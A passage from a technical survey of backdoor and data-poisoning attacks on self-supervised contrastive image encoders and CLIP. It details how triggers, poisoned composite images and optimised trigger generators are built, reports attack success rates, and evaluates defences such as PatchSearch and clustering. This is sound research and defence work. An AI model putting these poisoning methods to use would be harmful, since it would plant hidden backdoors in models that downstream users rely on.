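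The attack in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) depends on random cropping by design. Each poisoned image places a picture of the target class beside a triggered picture of something else, so that one crop often shows the first picture and the other crop shows the second. Training without random cropping reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 82.3% to 0.9%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 66.1% to 36.1%, so it is hardly a usable defence. A trigger that covers the whole picture, like CTRL's, appears in nearly every crop and probably depends less on cropping.

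### Stronger triggers help only up to a point

The lower bound on the similarity falls when *α* is large, but the similarity itself may not, so Li and colleagues measured how closely triggered images mix with the target class. They took 800 clean CIFAR10 images per class and made ten augmented copies of each. Then they added the trigger to 1,000 other images from all classes, found each one's 100 nearest neighbours among the clean copies, and calculated the share that belonged to the target class, which they call the entanglement ratio.

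As they strengthened the trigger in both the poisoned and the test pictures, the entanglement ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then gradually fell back to 0. The ASR followed the same pattern with some delay. They suggest the delay occurs because a classifier assigns a whole region to each class, so triggered pictures can move some way from the real trucks before their label changes. When they strengthened only the test-time trigger, the ASR kept rising over the range they tried, so the earlier fall in ASR comes from training with too strong a trigger.

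Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the attack success rate (ASR) also rose and then fell as patches grew wider. On SimCLR encoders, the ASR was 9.8% for a patch one pixel wide, 57.0% for five pixels and 0.1% for ten. With BYOL, it peaked at 65.6% at ten pixels and fell to 2.0% at fifteen. In classifiers trained with labels, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there.

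One explanation is that a poisoned image of a truck has to keep some of its original content. The truck leads the encoder to place the image near clean truck images, and the trigger leads it to place the image near other triggered images. If the trigger is too weak, the encoder doesn't link the image to other triggered images. If the trigger hides the truck, the encoder can match the two copies of the image by the trigger alone, and nothing links them to clean truck images.

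### Forces that weaken the link

Uniformity pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart, including those of two trucks with the same trigger. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* argues that this weakens the link between trigger and class. The paper tracked alignment and uniformity losses on triggered pictures while SimCLR trained on poisoned CIFAR10 data. Its own optimised trigger produced a lower alignment loss than CTRL and SSL-Backdoor, the 2021 patch attack by Saha and colleagues. Its uniformity loss was clearly higher, so the triggered pictures stayed closer together. It also had the highest attack success rate, but the three triggers differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of uniformity.

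Gathering triggered pictures together seems to be easier than placing them in the target class, which suggests that uniformity is not the main obstacle. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, re-tested six poisoning attacks in a single setup and found that triggered pictures cluster regardless of what they show, even in attacks with a low ASR. CTRL also did better on SimCLR (97.9%), which explicitly pushes pictures apart, than on BYOL (about 66%), which does not.

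Chen and colleagues blame the content that remains in a triggered picture. They split its embedding *v* into a part along the direction *u* of the target class and a remainder *v*⊥ at right angles to it. With *a* = *v*ᵀ*u* and *u* of length 1, the similarity to the target is

$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

If *a* and the remainder both have length 0.5, the similarity is 0.71. Halving the remainder or doubling *a* raises it to 0.89. Ordinary poisoning puts the trigger only on images of the target class, so it can increase *a* but never teaches the encoder to ignore a panda when the trigger is present.

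In a test of this idea, the attacker controlled training and paired triggered pictures of other things with pictures of the target class. With MoCo v2 training on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the attack success rate was 97.3%, against 50.9% for SSL-Backdoor. The same paper's composite images, which need no control over training, reached 84.8%. On CIFAR10, controlled pairs raised the rate only slightly (69.3% against 67.6%), so leftover content may matter less in datasets of small pictures with few classes.

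Augmentations can also damage the trigger, although the bound assumes they leave it intact. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* reports that adding blur to the victim's augmentations on ImageNet-100 cut CTRL's ASR from 35.62% to 1.04%, about the level of chance. In their 2025 re-test with SimCLR on CIFAR10, Chen and colleagues measured CTRL's ASR at 81.1% without blur and 22.0% with it. A trigger that survives only some augmentations may therefore fail, depending on which ones the victim uses.

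### Captions as the target

In image-text training, the caption acts much like a label. CLIP pulls each image's embedding towards that of its caption, so an attacker who writes the caption can choose where the image's embedding should move and no longer needs pictures of the target class.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor in a model trained on captioned images. They put a small checkerboard patch on assorted pictures and paired them with captions about the target class, which they found by searching the dataset for the class name, such as "basketball". Poisoning 300 of the 3 million pairs in the Conceptual Captions dataset, or 0.01%, gave an attack success rate of about 50% in zero-shot classification. Attacks on image-only datasets usually poison 0.5% to 1% of the data. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify one particular picture,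 with no trigger, succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs in 3 million.

The variety of captions matters for the same reason that BadEncoder needs its *L*₁ term. Training can match a poisoned image to its caption by moving either embedding towards the other, but only moving the image's embedding plants a backdoor in the image encoder. Using many different captions favours this, because changing the response to one patch is simpler than changing the embeddings of all the captions.

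In the attacked model, two ordinary pictures had an average similarity of about 0.1, while two pictures with the patch averaged 0.78. Carlini and Terzis divided this gap by the standard deviation of the ordinary similarities to get a measure that took less compute than the ASR, for which they had trained 32 models per setting. By this measure, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the data. 300 poisoned pairs had about the same effect in a dataset of 50,000 as in one of 3 million, while 75 pairs lost some of their effect in datasets of two million or more.

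Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked some of the time with 5 million and worked every time with 30 million. The experiments did not include larger models, though many current encoders are larger. With fewer than about 300 poisoned pairs, the model learned the patch better if it was always in the same corner. With more pairs, random positions worked better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test picture.

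A model could also be vulnerable as a zero-shot classifier while a linear classifier trained on its embeddings was not, which Carlini and Terzis do not explain. A zero-shot ASR therefore does not show how well the backdoor works when a user trains a classifier.

Later work used the same method. *CleanCLIP* (2023) tested a defence against 1,500 poisoned pairs from Conceptual Captions. Chen and colleagues trained CLIP on 50,000 pairs and used 250 pictures for the poisoning. When they gave the triggered pictures captions for the target class, the attack success rate was 87.1% if the pictures also showed that class and 100% if they showed other things. This fits their argument that the encoder has to learn to ignore the rest of the picture.

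### How these backdoors differ from those in labelled training

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* compared classifiers trained with labels to encoders trained contrastively, without labels, each with 1% of the training data poisoned. In labelled training, the trigger is an easy shortcut to the right answer, so the loss on poisoned pictures falls much faster than the loss on clean ones. In some tests it reached zero within a few epochs (passes through the data). In contrastive training, the two losses fall at a similar pace because the encoder learns about trucks and about the trigger from the same poisoned pictures.

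Backdoored classifiers trained with labels and backdoored contrastive encoders also differ in their embeddings. The classifier gives triggered pictures the target label, but their embeddings form a cluster well away from the clean pictures of that class, because labelled training only constrains the output. In contrastive encoders the two groups overlap. With MoCo on CIFAR100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR10, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of a clean target-class picture were poisoned pictures, and a similar share were clean pictures of the same class.

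The backdoor also develops through the layers, along with the network's ordinary abilities. A classifier trained on the output of an early block had 64.5% accuracy and an ASR of 15.2%, while one trained on the output of the final block had 83.1% accuracy and an ASR of 86.4%.

Many defences assume that the trigger is easy to learn or that the embeddings of triggered images are separate from those of clean images. The table shows how three of these defences performed on CIFAR10 against the same kind of frequency-domain trigger.

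| Defence | Labelled training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the 1% of training pictures with the most suspicious loss | Catches 92.8% of poisoned pictures | Catches 2.4% |
| Look for two groups of embeddings within a class, at 0.5% false alarms | Catches 63.0% | Catches 28.0% |
| Remove neurons that clean pictures hardly activate | ASR reaches 0 after about 240 neurons | ASR falls only as fast as accuracy |

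The first defence is barely better than chance on a contrastive encoder, since picking 1% of the pictures at random would catch 1% of the poisoned ones. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the smallest trigger that would move pictures into each class, and reports a backdoor when its score is above 2. For a patch trigger, the score averaged 4.57 with labelled training and 1.09 with contrastive training. Neural Cleanse missed the frequency-domain trigger with both kinds of training.

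Density was more useful for finding the triggered pictures, which overlap with the target class but lie much closer to one another than the clean pictures of any class do. Li and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the embeddings of the training data, removed the densest clusters and retrained. With 1% of the data poisoned, this caught 96.6% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly removed 10.2% of the clean ones. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98.3% to 13.3%, and accuracy from 82.1% to 80.1%. A stricter setting removed only 0.4% of the clean pictures but missed about 100 poisoned ones, which were enough for an ASR of 43.8%. Another algorithm caught 99.6% of the poisoned pictures with no false alarms, but took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds.

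Filtering needs the training data, which few users of a published encoder have. Li and colleagues also tried a repair that needs only the weights and removes the channels whose output could change most sharply when their input changes. It cut the ASR to 14.3%, with accuracy at 80.4%. The repair worked only when the threshold for removing a channel was between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations above the layer's average, whereas any threshold from 1.8 to 6.5 worked on the classifier trained with labels.

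## Patch triggers

Two arrays of the same size as the image describe a patch trigger. The pattern *p* holds the patch's colours, and the mask *m* is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The triggered version of an image *x* is

$$x\oplus e=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the original pixels remain. Inside it the pattern takes their place, whatever was there before.

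### How large the patch has to be

A patch's size in pixels means little without the size of the image. BadEncoder's 10×10 pixel square covers 9.8% of a 32×32 image. At 224×224, a common input size for larger encoders, a 24×24 square covers only 1.1% of the image, and many attackers use 50×50 squares, which cover 5.0%.

Jia and colleagues varied the width of their white square and found that BadEncoder's ASR was high once the square was wide enough. For an encoder trained on CIFAR10, the square had to be 10 pixels wide for traffic signs, 5 for STL10 and 3 for house numbers. For an encoder trained on STL10, 3 pixels were enough for traffic signs, so the minimum width depends on the encoder as well as the task. A 3 by 3 square covers less than 1% of these images.

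The trigger's colours hardly affected the attack success rate (ASR), which was 100% for a square of random pixels and 99.73% for the white one. The attack also worked on an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, where a white square of 50 by 50 pixels gave an ASR of at least 98.9% on all three tasks.

### Printed patches

The pixels of a patch don't depend on the image underneath and all sit in one place, so an attacker can print the patch and stick it on a real object without editing the image file. Jia and colleagues call their white square "physically realizable" for this reason, and Saha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian when someone shows the trigger to its camera. A faint pattern spread over the whole image can't be printed and attached to an object as simply.

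Both groups pasted their patches digitally, however, so they measured their success rates on perfect copies of the patch. A photograph of a sticker adds glare, tilt and changes of scale. If the encoder has learned the patch only in the bottom right corner, the sticker may also have to appear in that corner of the photograph, which an attacker can seldom arrange.

### Why position matters in poisoned data

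When the backdoor comes from training data, the encoder can learn about the patch only if random cropping leaves it in the image. Suppose the victim trains on 16 by 16 pixel crops of 32 by 32 pixel images. The crop's top left corner can be in 17 positions horizontally and 17 vertically, which makes 289 possible crops.

A 5 by 5 pixel patch in the bottom right corner of the image lies wholly inside only one possible crop, the one flush with that corner. A patch in the centre fits inside 144 crops (12 horizontal positions times 12 vertical ones). If the attacker places the patch at random each time, an average of 53 crops contain it.

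| Position of the patch | Crops that contain all of it | Chance that one crop does | Chance that both crops of an image do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right corner | 1 of 289 | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| Random | 53 of 289 on average | 18% | 5.4% |
| Centre | 144 of 289 | 50% | 25% |

The encoder can also learn something from parts of the patch, but only 25 of the 289 crops contain any of the corner patch, while all 289 contain part of the central patch. Real training uses crops of many sizes and resizes them to full size. This changes the numbers, but the corner patch remains at a disadvantage because only one position at each crop size contains all of it.

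In their paper on CTRL, Li and colleagues tested SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR10, poisoning 1% of the images with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels.

| Training method | ASR, random positions | ASR, fixed in the bottom right corner |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 33.2% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 46.2% | 11.2% |
| SimSiam | 53.1% | 10.7% |

The results for the corner patch are at chance level for ten classes. Li and colleagues ran the test because they suspected that augmentations distort patches and so make many of the poisoned images ineffective. The results fit that explanation well.

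BadEncoder's white square works in the same corner because an attacker who alters the weights also decides what the encoder trains on. The term *L*₀ uses uncropped shadow images with the trigger already in place, so every triggered image contains the full patch in the same position as at test time.

Patch placement also seems to matter less when training on captions, since Carlini and Terzis succeeded with a patch that was always in one corner. Each image is paired with a caption rather than a second crop, so the patch probably needs to survive cropping only once.

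### SSL-Backdoor

Saha and colleagues made ten patches by enlarging random 4×4-pixel images into blurry coloured squares of 50×50 pixels, and paired each with a different target class from ImageNet-100. For each pair, they pasted the patch at random positions on half the training images of the class, about 650 images, and trained encoders with several self-supervised methods. They then trained a linear classifier on 1% of the labels and tested it on 5,000 images with the patch added. The table shows how many of the 4,950 test images from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class, averaged over the ten pairs.

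| Training method | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder | Share of the 4,950, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |

The attack barely affected Jigsaw and RotNet, older methods that learn by reassembling shuffled pieces of an image or predicting how far it has been rotated. It had more effect on MoCo v2, MSF and BYOL, which train the encoder to produce similar representations for different copies of an image. It also did little to a masked autoencoder (82 errors, against 13 for a clean one), though the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, which may have weakened the backdoor. Switching to Jigsaw or RotNet is a poor defence because their accuracy on clean images was only about 20%, compared with 50 to 62% for the others.

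Results for individual target classes vary widely around the averages. With BYOL, 3,682 of the 4,950 images were misclassified as gas masks, but only 289 as vacuum cleaners. The clean encoder already made 126 vacuum cleaner errors. An attacker who can't test the result can't know which outcome to expect.

The backdoor was more effective when more images were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, which meant poisoning every training image of the target class, the MoCo v2 figure rose from 461 to 1,683. At 0.05%, it was almost the same as for a clean encoder. Training the user's classifier on more labels also made the backdoor more effective. With 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the BYOL figure rose to 1,872.

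In a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a patch meant to make images be classified as Rottweilers also caused some to be classified as Dobermans, Staffordshire bull terriers and other dog breeds. The patch seems to move an image into a region of the embedding space that a classifier with fine-grained classes divides among several labels.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether the attack depends on pairs in which only one copy contains the patch. They had MoCo v2 compare a copy of each poisoned image with a copy of the same image without the patch, and the errors fell from 461 to 52. They conclude that the attack probably doesn't exploit such pairs. They suggest that the encoder instead learns to detect the patch because it looks the same in both copies, then associates it with the class it always accompanies.

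The test may be less decisive than it looks. Both copies came from the same photograph, for example of a dog, so the encoder could often match them by the dog and learn to ignore the patch, as it learns to ignore changes of colour. If one crop contains only the patch and the other only the dog, the encoder has to connect the two to match them. Two later attacks deliberately create pairs like this.

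### CorruptEncoder

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, designed an attack called CorruptEncoder around random cropping. The attacker cuts an object of the target class out of a reference image, pastes it onto an unrelated background and puts the patch elsewhere on that background. The aim is for one random crop to fall inside the object while the other contains the whole patch and none of the object. For crops of side *s*, let *p*₁(*s*) and *p*₂(*s*) be the probabilities of these two events. The attacker arranges the image to maximise

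$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where *S* is the shorter side of the background, so *p* averages over all crop sizes up to that limit.

When the object is on the left, the best layout places it against the left edge, makes the background exactly as tall as the object and centres the patch in the remaining space. Zhang and colleagues prove that these choices are optimal. They found numerically that the best background width is about twice the object's width.

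For example, if the object is 100 by 100 pixels, the patch 20 by 20 and each crop 60 by 60, a background 150 pixels wide leaves only 50 pixels beside the object, so no crop can contain the patch without touching the object. At 200 pixels, a crop falls inside the object 29% of the time and captures the patch alone 29% of the time, so *p*₁*p*₂ is 8.2%. At 300 pixels, both probabilities drop to 17% because more crops land on empty background, and the product is 2.8%. In experiments, the ASR also peaked when the background was twice as wide as the object.

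Zhang and colleagues compared CorruptEncoder with SSL-Backdoor by training MoCo v2 encoders on one set of 100 ImageNet classes, with 650 poisoned images for each attack.

| User's task | ASR, SSL-Backdoor | ASR, CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| The same hundred classes | 5.5% | 96.2% |
| A different hundred classes | 14.3% | 89.9% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 4.6% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1.0% | 89.0% |

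CorruptEncoder needed only three reference images, whereas SSL-Backdoor used hundreds when the dataset had that many. CorruptEncoder's 40-by-40-pixel patch was also slightly smaller than the one in the original SSL-Backdoor experiments. With CorruptEncoder, clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the clean encoder's on all four tasks.

As with BadEncoder, the attack fails if the user's classifier misclassifies the reference objects. A variant called CorruptEncoder+ therefore uses a fifth of the poisoned images to pair the reference images with other pictures of the target class, which pulls the reference images' embeddings towards the centre of that class. With five extra pictures, the ASR on cats and dogs rose from 72.1% to 93.6%.

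The same idea helps with captioned data. The attack by Carlini and Terzis ties the patch to the name of the target class, so it fails if that name rarely appears with a fitting picture in the training data. On a dataset of 500,000 captioned images, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 94% for this attack when the target was street signs, but 0% when it was Rottweilers. CorruptEncoder, which uses half of its poisoned pairs to teach the model what a Rottweiler looks like, reached 57% on Rottweilers.

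### Noisy Alignment

Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues' composite-image attack, places the patch on a picture of another object, which the encoder learns to ignore. CorruptEncoder also places its patch on an unrelated background, but usually one of scenery rather than an object that competes for the label.

A similar calculation determines the layout. The picture of the target class and the triggered picture are squares of equal size with no gap between them, and the patch is in the centre of the triggered one. The attacker varies their order and whether they are side by side or one above the other. In 2025, Chen and colleagues re-tested the earlier attacks alongside their own on ImageNet-100, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

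| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

Noisy Alignment did best with all four training methods, though its lead over SSL-Backdoor's simple patch ranged from 46 points with SimSiam to 1 point with BYOL. It also requires more from the attacker than CorruptEncoder does. In these tests it used about 650 reference images, as many as there were poisoned images, while CorruptEncoder used three.

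CorruptEncoder+ did much worse here than in its own paper, and SSL-Backdoor much better, so rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Longer training may partly explain the CorruptEncoder result. Chen and colleagues trained for 300 epochs instead of 200 and measured the ASR at the end, but CorruptEncoder's ASR reached 60 to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often declined. They suspect that uniformity gradually weakens the link between the patch and the reference images.

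Both attacks depend on two crops landing in different parts of an image, so a victim can stop them by cropping images differently during training. Zhang and colleagues took the second crop from an area only slightly larger than the first, so that the two crops tend to contain the same thing, either the object or the patch. This cut CorruptEncoder's ASR from 89.9% to 0.9% but also cut accuracy from 61.2% to 56.3%. With a looser limit, accuracy recovered to 61.0% but the ASR rose to 84.1%. Chen and colleagues instead required each crop to cover at least 80% of the image, which reduced Noisy Alignment's ASR to 0.5% but lowered accuracy by 23 points.

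### What gives a patch away

Software can exploit three properties of a patch. It is local, so a small area accounts for a large change in the embedding. It is repeated, because the attacker puts the same pixels on hundreds of images. It also strongly influences the network's output, so heat maps of the most influential areas tend to highlight it.

DECREE, which checks trained encoders, relies on the patch being small, and some methods for screening incoming images look for areas that attract unusual attention. PatchSearch uses all three properties to clean the training data. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues introduced it in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) for defenders who have no labels or trusted images and don't know what the patch looks like.

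The defender first trains an encoder on the suspect data, so the encoder learns the backdoor too, and then sorts the embeddings of the training images into 1,000 clusters. These clusters replace the missing class labels. For a given image, Grad-CAM scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the image's cluster assignment. PatchSearch then cuts out the 60 by 60 pixel square with the highest scores as the candidate trigger.

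PatchSearch then pastes the candidate patch onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the candidate's cluster. It uses images from the middle of their own clusters because these are hard to move. A real trigger moves many more of them than an ordinary patch, such as a dog's ear, so the count serves as the poison score for the image the candidate came from.

Scoring every image would be slow and mostly wasteful, so PatchSearch scores only about 6% of the dataset. It scores two random images per cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores and repeats until none are left. It then uses the 20 highest-scoring squares as examples to train a small classifier to recognise images with such a patch. The defender removes every training image the classifier flags and trains a new encoder on the rest.

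Against SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100, the classifier found 98 to 99% of the poisoned images. Only 48 to 60% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it also removed several hundred clean ones, a small share of the 127,000 in the dataset. Tejankar and colleagues compared PatchSearch with a simpler defence, i-CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into the training images so that the encoder relies less on any one small area. The table shows the ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a newer and larger type of network than ResNet-18.

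| Encoder | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 14.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

PatchSearch changed clean accuracy by less than half a point, and i-CutMix improved it, by about 5 points with the two MoCo methods. Pasting black boxes or random noise into the images gave almost no protection, so the pasted pieces apparently have to come from real images.

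The backdoor in the MoCo v2 encoder was too weak for PatchSearch to find, so Tejankar and colleagues cleaned the data with the ViT-B encoder, which had learned the patch better, and then trained the ResNet-18 on what was left. They recommend searching with a model that is easy to attack, even if the defender intends to use another. The search works best when the square is close to the size of the patch. A defender who doesn't know the patch size can try several sizes and keep the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their average.

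Tejankar and colleagues state that their method, PatchSearch, assumes a patch smaller than the objects in the images. Its success also seems to depend on how the attacker builds the poisoned images. When Chen and colleagues ran it against Noisy Alignment with MoCo v2, it removed 38,710 images, including about 300 poisoned ones. These were 46% of the poisoned images, not much better than the roughly 30% that removing the same number at random would catch. The ASR afterwards was 61.0% with MoCo v2 and 77.1% with SimSiam.

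They don't explain the failure. Grad-CAM may pick out the target-class half of the composite image instead of the patch, since either half could explain why the image falls in its cluster. PatchSearch would then cut out a piece of an ordinary object and never score the patch.

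## Optimised triggers

CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment keep the patch fixed and rearrange the image around it. An attacker can instead optimise the trigger itself, adjusting its pixels or the network that generates them until the trigger scores well on some measure.

It makes sense to search for a trigger because contrastive training can defeat one chosen in advance. Cropping, recolouring and blurring may damage the trigger, and uniformity, which pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart, scatters the triggered ones. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested fixed triggers by poisoning CIFAR10 with SSL-Backdoor's patch or CTRL's frequency pattern, using trucks as the target class, and training SimCLR for 800 epochs. After each epoch they measured the similarity between the average embedding of the triggered pictures and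 the average truck embedding, and divided it by the mean similarity to all ten classes. Neither trigger brought the triggered pictures clearly closer to trucks than to other classes at any point in training.

### Rehearsing the victim's training

Their own method, bi-level trigger optimisation (BLTO), has the attacker rehearse what the victim will do. The attacker trains a stand-in encoder *f*, with weights *θ*, on data poisoned with the current trigger, and then adjusts the trigger according to how that encoder responds. A second network, the generator *g* with weights *ψ*, adds the trigger: it takes a picture *x* and outputs the triggered version *g*(*x*). The objective is

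$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\,f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_b}\,L_{\text{CL}}(x;\theta)$$

where *x* is any picture from a clean dataset, *x*ᵣ is a picture of the target class, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are random augmentations. *D*_b is the clean dataset plus triggered pictures of the target class, and *L*_CL is the ordinary contrastive loss.

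The inner problem, the condition on the right, requires *f* to be the encoder that normal contrastive training would produce from the poisoned data. The outer problem, on the left, is to find generator weights for which *f* embeds any triggered image close to the target class, even after augmentation.

The two problems depend on each other, because every change to the generator changes the poisoned data and therefore the encoder. Training a new encoder from scratch after each change would take far too long, so BLTO alternates between training the stand-in for some steps on the current poisoned data and adjusting the generator for some steps with the stand-in frozen. At intervals it restarts the stand-in from random weights so that the search doesn't settle on a poor solution.

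A hypothetical example shows why simulating the victim's training matters. Suppose that, in an untouched encoder, adding a pattern of fine dots to a dog picture gives it a similarity of 0.9 to trucks, while adding broad shading gives only 0.5. After the encoder is trained on poisoned data with blur, the dots give 0.2 and the shading gives 0.8. A search against the untouched encoder would pick the dots, whereas BLTO would pick the shading.

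Sun and colleagues removed each half of the method in turn on CIFAR10. The full method had an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.6% to 97.2%, depending on how the victim trained. Without the inner problem, the ASR was 72.0% on SimCLR and 60.1% on BYOL but only 17.4% on SimSiam. Without the outer problem, the ASR was 12 to 13%, barely above chance.

### Eight levels out of 255

A digital picture stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. BLTO lets none of them change by more than 8. With the numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit is

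$$\lVert g_\psi(x)-x\rVert_\infty\leq\frac{8}{255}$$

where the norm on the left is the largest single change anywhere in the picture. A pixel of (120, 200, 64) may become (128, 192, 61) but not (130, 200, 64). If the generator's output goes too far, BLTO moves it back to the limit.

The limit applies to each colour value separately, so the generator can alter all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 picture. A patch instead replaces a few pixels completely. The attack success rate rises if the attacker loosens the limit or poisons more pictures.

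BLTO's generator computes a trigger from each picture, so the trigger varies between pictures, unlike a fixed white square. For an ImageNet-100 picture with "nautilus" as the target class, the difference between the original and the triggered version shows tentacle-like lines across the whole image. Sun and colleagues argue that such a pattern is hard to crop away and resembles the target class, and that its variety makes it less affected by uniformity. The evidence for the resemblance is mainly that one example. The evidence that the trigger survives augmentation is better, because its ASR stayed at about 99% when the victim added blur.

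An optimised trigger may work poorly if it was optimised for a different kind of training. Narcissus, an earlier attack, optimises its trigger for classifiers trained with labels. Sun and colleagues tested it on SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, which train without labels, and let it change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, four times BLTO's limit. They measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 73.0% on SimCLR, 58.6% on BYOL and 3.5% on SimSiam.

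### Results with 1% of the data poisoned

In the main tests the attacker always used SimSiam for the stand-in, whatever the victim used.

| Dataset and target class | Victim's training | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, SSL-Backdoor | ASR, CTRL | ASR, BLTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, truck | SimCLR | 10.0% | 20.8% | 32.2% | 91.3% |
| | BYOL | 10.4% | 17.0% | 23.9% | 94.8% |
| | SimSiam | 10.1% | 12.9% | 34.8% | 84.6% |
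| CIFAR100, apple | SimCLR | 1.1% | 33.6% | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| | BYOL | 0.9% | 41.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| | SimSiam | 1.0% | 10.2% | 65.0% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100, nautilus | SimCLR | 1.1% | 6.2% | 46.6% | 96.5% |
| | BYOL | 1.0% | 13.9% | 43.2% | 99.8% |
| | SimSiam | 1.0% | 13.1% | 35.6% | 98.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points for SimSiam on CIFAR10 and by no more than about 0.3 points in the other eight cases.

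The lead over CTRL is less certain than it looks in the table. The CTRL paper reports an ASR of 85.3% for SimCLR on CIFAR10, not 32.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the victim's training, which produces encoders with about 90% clean accuracy in their set-up and about 80% in the CTRL paper. They argue that a real victim would prefer the more accurate encoder. However, Dai and colleagues measured an ASR of 97.9% for CTRL on SimCLR in their 2026 re-test, so the ranking of the two attacks evidently depends on the set-up.

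At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker alters 500 images in CIFAR10, a tenth of the truck images. In CIFAR100 and ImageNet-100, each class makes up 1% of the data, so the same rate means altering every image of an apple or a nautilus. Someone who plants images on public websites could hardly alter a whole class, so the CIFAR10 results are probably the better guide to real attacks.

### Transfer to other encoders and other data

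An attacker who poisons data doesn't know which network the victim will train. Sun and colleagues built their CIFAR10 trigger with a ResNet-18 and tested it on seven other convolutional networks, from ResNet-50 to small ones designed for phones. With SimCLR training, the ASR ranged from 86.8% to 93.4%. Doubling or halving the victim's batch size or learning rate had little effect on the ASR.

The trigger transferred less well to a vision transformer. On ImageNet-100, a generator trained against a ResNet-34 had an attack success rate of 96.5% on that network and 82.7% on a small transformer. Many current encoders are much larger transformers than the one tested.

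The training method also made some difference. On MoCo, BLTO seems to have reached 81.9%, against 26.8% for CTRL. The paper's appendix prints these figures under another test's heading. This appears to be a mistake, since the table headed MoCo gives an ASR of 90.9% for an encoder with no backdoor.

To test the attack on data the attacker hadn't seen, Sun and colleagues mixed the poisoned CIFAR10 pictures into training sets partly drawn from CIFAR100. The ASR was 91.3% when all the data came from CIFAR10, 96.9% when half did, and 99.4% when only 1% did. The poisoned trucks made up 1% of the set, so in the last case they must have been the only CIFAR10 pictures in it. The attack therefore doesn't need the victim's clean pictures to resemble the attacker's.

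Users often apply an encoder to a task unlike its training data, and there is less evidence about the attacks in that setting. Zhang and colleagues object in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* that BLTO and CTRL need the user's task to match the encoder's training data. Sun and colleagues trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR10 and built the classifier on STL10, with an ASR of 87.6% to 96.2%. They describe the two datasets as not overlapping. The images are different, but nine of the ten classes are the same, including trucks, so the test is weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a classifier for traffic signs or tissue samples.

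### Keeping away from the augmentations

In BLTO, the attacker can only add images to someone else's training data. INACTIVE, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, assumes that the attacker can modify the encoder's weights, as in BadEncoder, and knows which augmentations the encoder's developer used. It searches for a trigger that is hard to see but unlike those augmentations, because the encoder has learned to ignore them.

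INACTIVE also uses a generator, so its trigger varies with the picture as well. The generator's loss has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{stealthy}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{disentangle}}+\beta\,L_{\text{alignment}}$$

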